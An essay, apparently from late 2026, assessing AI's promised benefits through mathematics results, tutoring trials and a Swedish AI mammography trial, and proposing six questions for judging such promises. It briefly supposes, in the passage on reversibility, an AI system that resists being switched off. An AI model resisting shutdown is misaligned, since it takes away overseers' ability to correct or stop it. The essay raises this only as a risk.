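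His evidence for the third claim comes from psychology. In several studies, patients with HIV or breast cancer who believed they could influence their health tended to do better, perhaps because they felt less stress and took better care of themselves. This is weak support for a claim about whole societies. Some of those patients may have been hopeful because they were already less ill. More importantly, a patient can act on her hope by taking her medicine, whereas most people who hope that AI will cure disease can only wait. Danaher says that nobody should sit back and assume things will turn out well, but an executive who calls the good future inevitable invites people to do roughly that.

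A stronger argument for hope is that it helps people cooperate. A rural power line was worth building only if enough farmers joined, and each had reason to pay the fee only if he expected his neighbours to pay too. A shared picture of lit barns could get them all to sign. In *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) similarly argue to researchers that people can't create a good future without some idea of what it looks like. But shared hope can also get people to cooperate on projects that nobody should build, as it did with the 80,000 people who bought shares in Lesseps's Panama Canal.

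### What AI had delivered by late 2026

AI's clearest successes are in mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder, nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to check.

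A mathematical answer is easier to check than a medical treatment, because no one has to wait for patients to recover, and AI has done less well where checking is harder. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. They asked leading AI agents to write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 a research group tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

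Altman's prediction that intelligence would become very cheap is coming true. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests has fallen 13-fold a year. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on an exam in PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. Roodman and Bye say that test scores are an imperfect guide to useful work, and the price decline slows to less than fivefold a year once a level of performance is two years old. Still, no other technology they examined became cheaper so fast.

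A lower price per task doesn't mean a smaller total burden on everyone else. Danaher describes the same dispute about drinks cans, which weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and less than 13 grams by 2011. Optimists point to the lighter cans, while critics reply that the world keeps using more resources in total. Data centres have likewise kept using more electricity, even though each AI task needs less.

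Three randomised trials of AI tutors, all reported in 2026, had mixed results. In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*. The stronger students gained most. In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that an educational website helped pupils about equally little with or without an AI tutor, largely because pupils seldom used the tutor. At an American university, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that students with access to a tutor got grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students in other sections of the same course. Teacher direction may explain the difference, but three trials in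 such different places can't establish that.

The best medical evidence comes from a trial in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to either standard or AI-supported breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each X-ray. In AI-supported screening, an AI system sorted the X-rays by risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the low-risk X-rays, and two read the rest.

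| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers that appeared in the next two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An earlier analysis had also found that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. These are excellent results for a service short of radiologists. However, the table shows that screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, and that drop of 11 could easily be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been discovered within two years. Some of those women will have benefited from early treatment, but others may have been treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them, and it will take years of further screening to learn how many.

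Even here, the announcement claimed more than the data supported. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports the 12% fall in later cancers as an established effect. Gommers and colleagues had set out to show that AI was no more than 20% worse. Their estimate ranged from 35% fewer later cancers to 18% more, which met that standard but did not establish a fall.

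Other studies suggest that the results depend on how clinics use the software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compared an AI system with the first human reader at five screening services. For every 1,000 women, the AI found about two more cancers but called back ten more women for further tests. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists gave fewer false alarms with AI support but found 75% of cancers instead of 81%. Half the X-rays in that experiment showed cancer, far more than in any real clinic, so it points to a risk in how people use such tools more than it predicts results in clinics.

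### How much of it is a con?

In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, and Emily Bender, a linguist, call AGI a vague term for a technology that will "somehow" bring endless abundance. They argue that the term lets its promoters avoid accountability while collecting billions. They also object to the idea that a program good at one thing, such as predicting words, can do important social and economic work. Their examples include Governor Newsom's suggestion that AI could help solve homelessness in California and a forecast by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that autonomous AI scientists could eliminate all diseases in five to ten years.

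Part of this argument is now out of date. Hanna and Bender listed "doing science autonomously" among the things that only a believer in AGI would expect of a word predictor, but in 2026 such models settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Anyone who still rejects the promises because the machines merely predict words has to explain those proofs. The Swedish trial is weaker evidence against their argument, because its software reads X-rays and has nothing to do with AGI.

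Much of Hanna and Bender's argument still holds. AGI has no agreed definition, and homelessness in California has more to do with a shortage of homes, and with who can block their construction, than with a shortage of intelligence. Hanna and Bender also point out that the promise of AGI helped motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives had just passed when they wrote. Congress later dropped the ban, but their worry was about how people use the promise of AGI, and better models make that promise more useful for justifying such measures.

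It helps to keep these complaints separate. In *VET*, the computer scientist Morris (2026) sorts talk about AI by valence, effectiveness and trajectory, or roughly whether the speaker thinks AI is good, whether it works and where it is heading. Hanna and Bender's objections to the industry's power don't depend on their low opinion of its products. Combining the two can reduce critics' influence, because people who insist that a technology doesn't work are unlikely to take part in deciding who will own it. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the left has largely refused to take AI seriously and has left the debate to the right.

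Hanna and Bender end by telling readers to ask what problem the speaker wants to paper over, which is useful to ask even about good projects. For example, AI-supported screening helps hospitals cope with a shortage of radiologists, which governments could have eased by training more.

### Six questions to ask of a promise

Danaher observes that societies already have ways of choosing between ideas. Markets pick the profitable ones, democracies the popular ones and scientists the ones that others can replicate, while regulators pick those that fit the rules. None of these methods specifically picks ideas that do more good than harm. Six questions can help with that:

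1. Is the benefit specific and measurable? If it isn't, nobody can tell when the promise has failed.
2. Does it come from the same system that imposes the cost? If it doesn't, people could have the benefit and refuse the cost.
3. Is sharing it binding? A promise that nobody can enforce, like the duty to humanity in OpenAI's charter, lasts only as long as the company wants it to.
4. Do the people who bear the cost have a say? They know about costs that promoters overlook, and they can turn down a bad bargain.
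5. Can people reverse the step? Forecasts about technology are poor, so someone will have to correct mistakes.
6. Did anyone consider a less costly route? A benefit can justify only the harm that is necessary to get it.

The table applies them to the Swedish screening and to Amodei's and Hassabis's promise that AI will defeat most disease.

| Question | AI-supported mammography | AI will defeat most disease |
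|---|---|---|
| Specific and measurable? | Yes, though the trial did not measure deaths | Partly |
| Same system as the cost? | Yes | Disputed |
| Sharing binding? | Largely, through public screening | No |
| A say for those who bear the cost? | Mostly | Patients in drug trials, yes; everyone else, hardly |
| Reversible? | Yes, while enough radiologists remain | A drug, yes; a powerful general system, perhaps not |
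| Less costly route considered? | Partly | Seldom |

Mammography does well mostly because its benefits and risks fall on the same people. The women who may have a cancer found early also risk a false alarm or needless treatment. They can decline the screening, and voters elect the regional councils that run Swedish health care. It is less clear who will benefit from the time saved. Gommers hopes that radiologists will spend it on other patients, but a council could just as well cut their jobs.

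Cutting posts would also make the step harder to reverse. Doctors can lose a skill they no longer practise, and a clinic can't go back to its old method if nobody remembers how to do it well. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied Polish clinics that had begun to use AI to spot growths in the bowel. When the doctors there worked without it, they found a precancerous growth in 22% of examinations, compared with 28% before the AI arrived. The study was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

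On the last question, the trial compared AI with the existing service, a comparison that many promoters of new technology never make. It did not compare AI with hiring more radiologists, and nobody has yet published the cost-effectiveness study the researchers want. Hiring more radiologists may not be practical. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, notes that new guidelines extend screening to more age groups while radiologists are already scarce.

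The promise about disease is less vague than its critics suggest, because Hassabis gave a range of dates and anyone will be able to check by 2035 whether he was right. That is a long wait, though, and few of the forecasts include milestones for 2028 or 2030. Amodei expects the cures to come from general models, while Klein expects them from specialised tools. The mathematical proofs somewhat support Amodei's view, since general models produced them, but the breast-screening result supports Klein's, since it came from a specialised system that its makers had trained and tested on some 200,000 examinations.

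The weakest part of the promise is that the benefits will be shared. Drugs that kept people with HIV alive became standard in rich countries in 1996, at more than $10,000 per patient per year. An Indian manufacturer offered them for $350 a year in 2001, but most African patients waited years longer. No leading AI company is known to have made a binding commitment to do better with the medicines its models help find.

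Some steps are easier to reverse than others. Regulators can withdraw a drug, and sometimes an AI model. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered Anthropic in mid-2026 to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and within hours the company had disabled both models for every customer. But nobody can recall a model that the public has already downloaded, and a system that resisted being switched off would be worse.

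Companies say the least about the safer route to a promised benefit. Kapoor and colleagues describe two camps. One expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon. The other replies that the obstacle is clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues think the second camp is right about the obstacle but should go on to consider how trials could be made faster. They ask, for instance, what prevents more testing by computer simulation. Faster trials would help patients whether a person or any kind of AI found the drug, and they wouldn't add to the risk of catastrophe, though a hurried trial can miss a side effect.

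The promise is currently a good reason to spend money on medical AI, but a weak reason to accept a danger to everyone. The companies could strengthen the promise without any new discoveries in biology. They could sign contracts to supply medicines to poor countries at cost, and publish each year how many medicines had passed their final trials and which kind of system had found them.

### Where the questions mislead

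Researchers at an early stage would fail the first question and could hardly answer the third. The biologists who first noticed CRISPR in bacteria had no benefit to measure or share. That didn't matter, because their work cost little and endangered nobody. The greater the harm or risk to outsiders, the better the answers should have to be.

This rule is hard to apply to the largest AI models. Training one is also early research, because nobody knows beforehand exactly what it will be able to do, but it may do great harm to outsiders. If the developer can't say what the benefit will be, it matters even more whether others have a say and whether anyone can stop the project.

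Measurements can also mislead. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives the example of software that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The software did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A company that knows which number people will judge it by can also work on improving that number while neglecting patients.

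Some good steps are meant to be irreversible, such as the eradication of smallpox. Giving people a say can let a few households block a power line that a whole city needs. Caution also does harm when patients die waiting for a decision. The questions can help show where a promise is weak, but someone still has to decide how much each weakness matters.

### Who could ask them?

A company that answers these questions about itself has an interest in the result. In the United States, the closest thing to an outside examiner comes from the White House Accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal safety teams by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their technical controls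 by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the arrangement as self-regulation. A "morally binding" commitment does not satisfy the third question. Financial audits show what else is necessary. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, and this went badly wrong at Enron, an energy company whose auditor approved misleading accounts until the company collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect auditors. AI auditors have no such board, and no law specifies what they must examine or publish.

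These auditors will also look mainly at safety, which bears on whether people can stop or correct a system. Nobody has asked them to check the claimed benefits, though they could do so fairly easily, because many of the claims rest on figures that a company already holds, such as how much electricity its models use or how it calculated a saving in emissions. An auditor with access to those records could have spotted the solar panels that Google's total seems to include.

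Local costs need a different institution, such as a community benefit agreement. In these contracts, local groups usually drop their opposition to a development in return for jobs, money or limits on the project. One of the first, signed in 2001 for a large development beside the Staples Center in Los Angeles, covered local hiring, affordable housing and parks. A similar contract for a data centre could cap its water use, limit generator noise and protect households from higher electricity bills. Neighbours would have a say in the terms, and a court could enforce what the developer promised them.

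The value of these agreements depends heavily on who signs for the neighbours. At Atlantic Yards, a development in Brooklyn, some of the groups that signed had taken money from the developer. The agreements also work only for people who live near something the company wants to build, because other people have no building permit to withhold. That excludes a novelist whose book is in the training data, and someone on another continent whom a catastrophe would also harm.

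Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want to reform existing institutions, such as drug regulators, professions and courts. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will adapt much more slowly, so the benefits will depend on how well those institutions change. They call society's resilience, its ability to withstand attacks and accidents, the most neglected defence against AI's dangers. They criticise people who treat existing arrangements as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars as an example. Their plans are at an early stage, since they announced them along with the research organisation that is meant to carry them out.

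Health services could start testing sooner. The Swedish Cancer Society and public bodies paid for the mammography trial, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the software's seller to find out whether it worked. Similar funders could pay for a trial that compares a general model with a specialised one on the same patients and measures how much electricity and money each uses.
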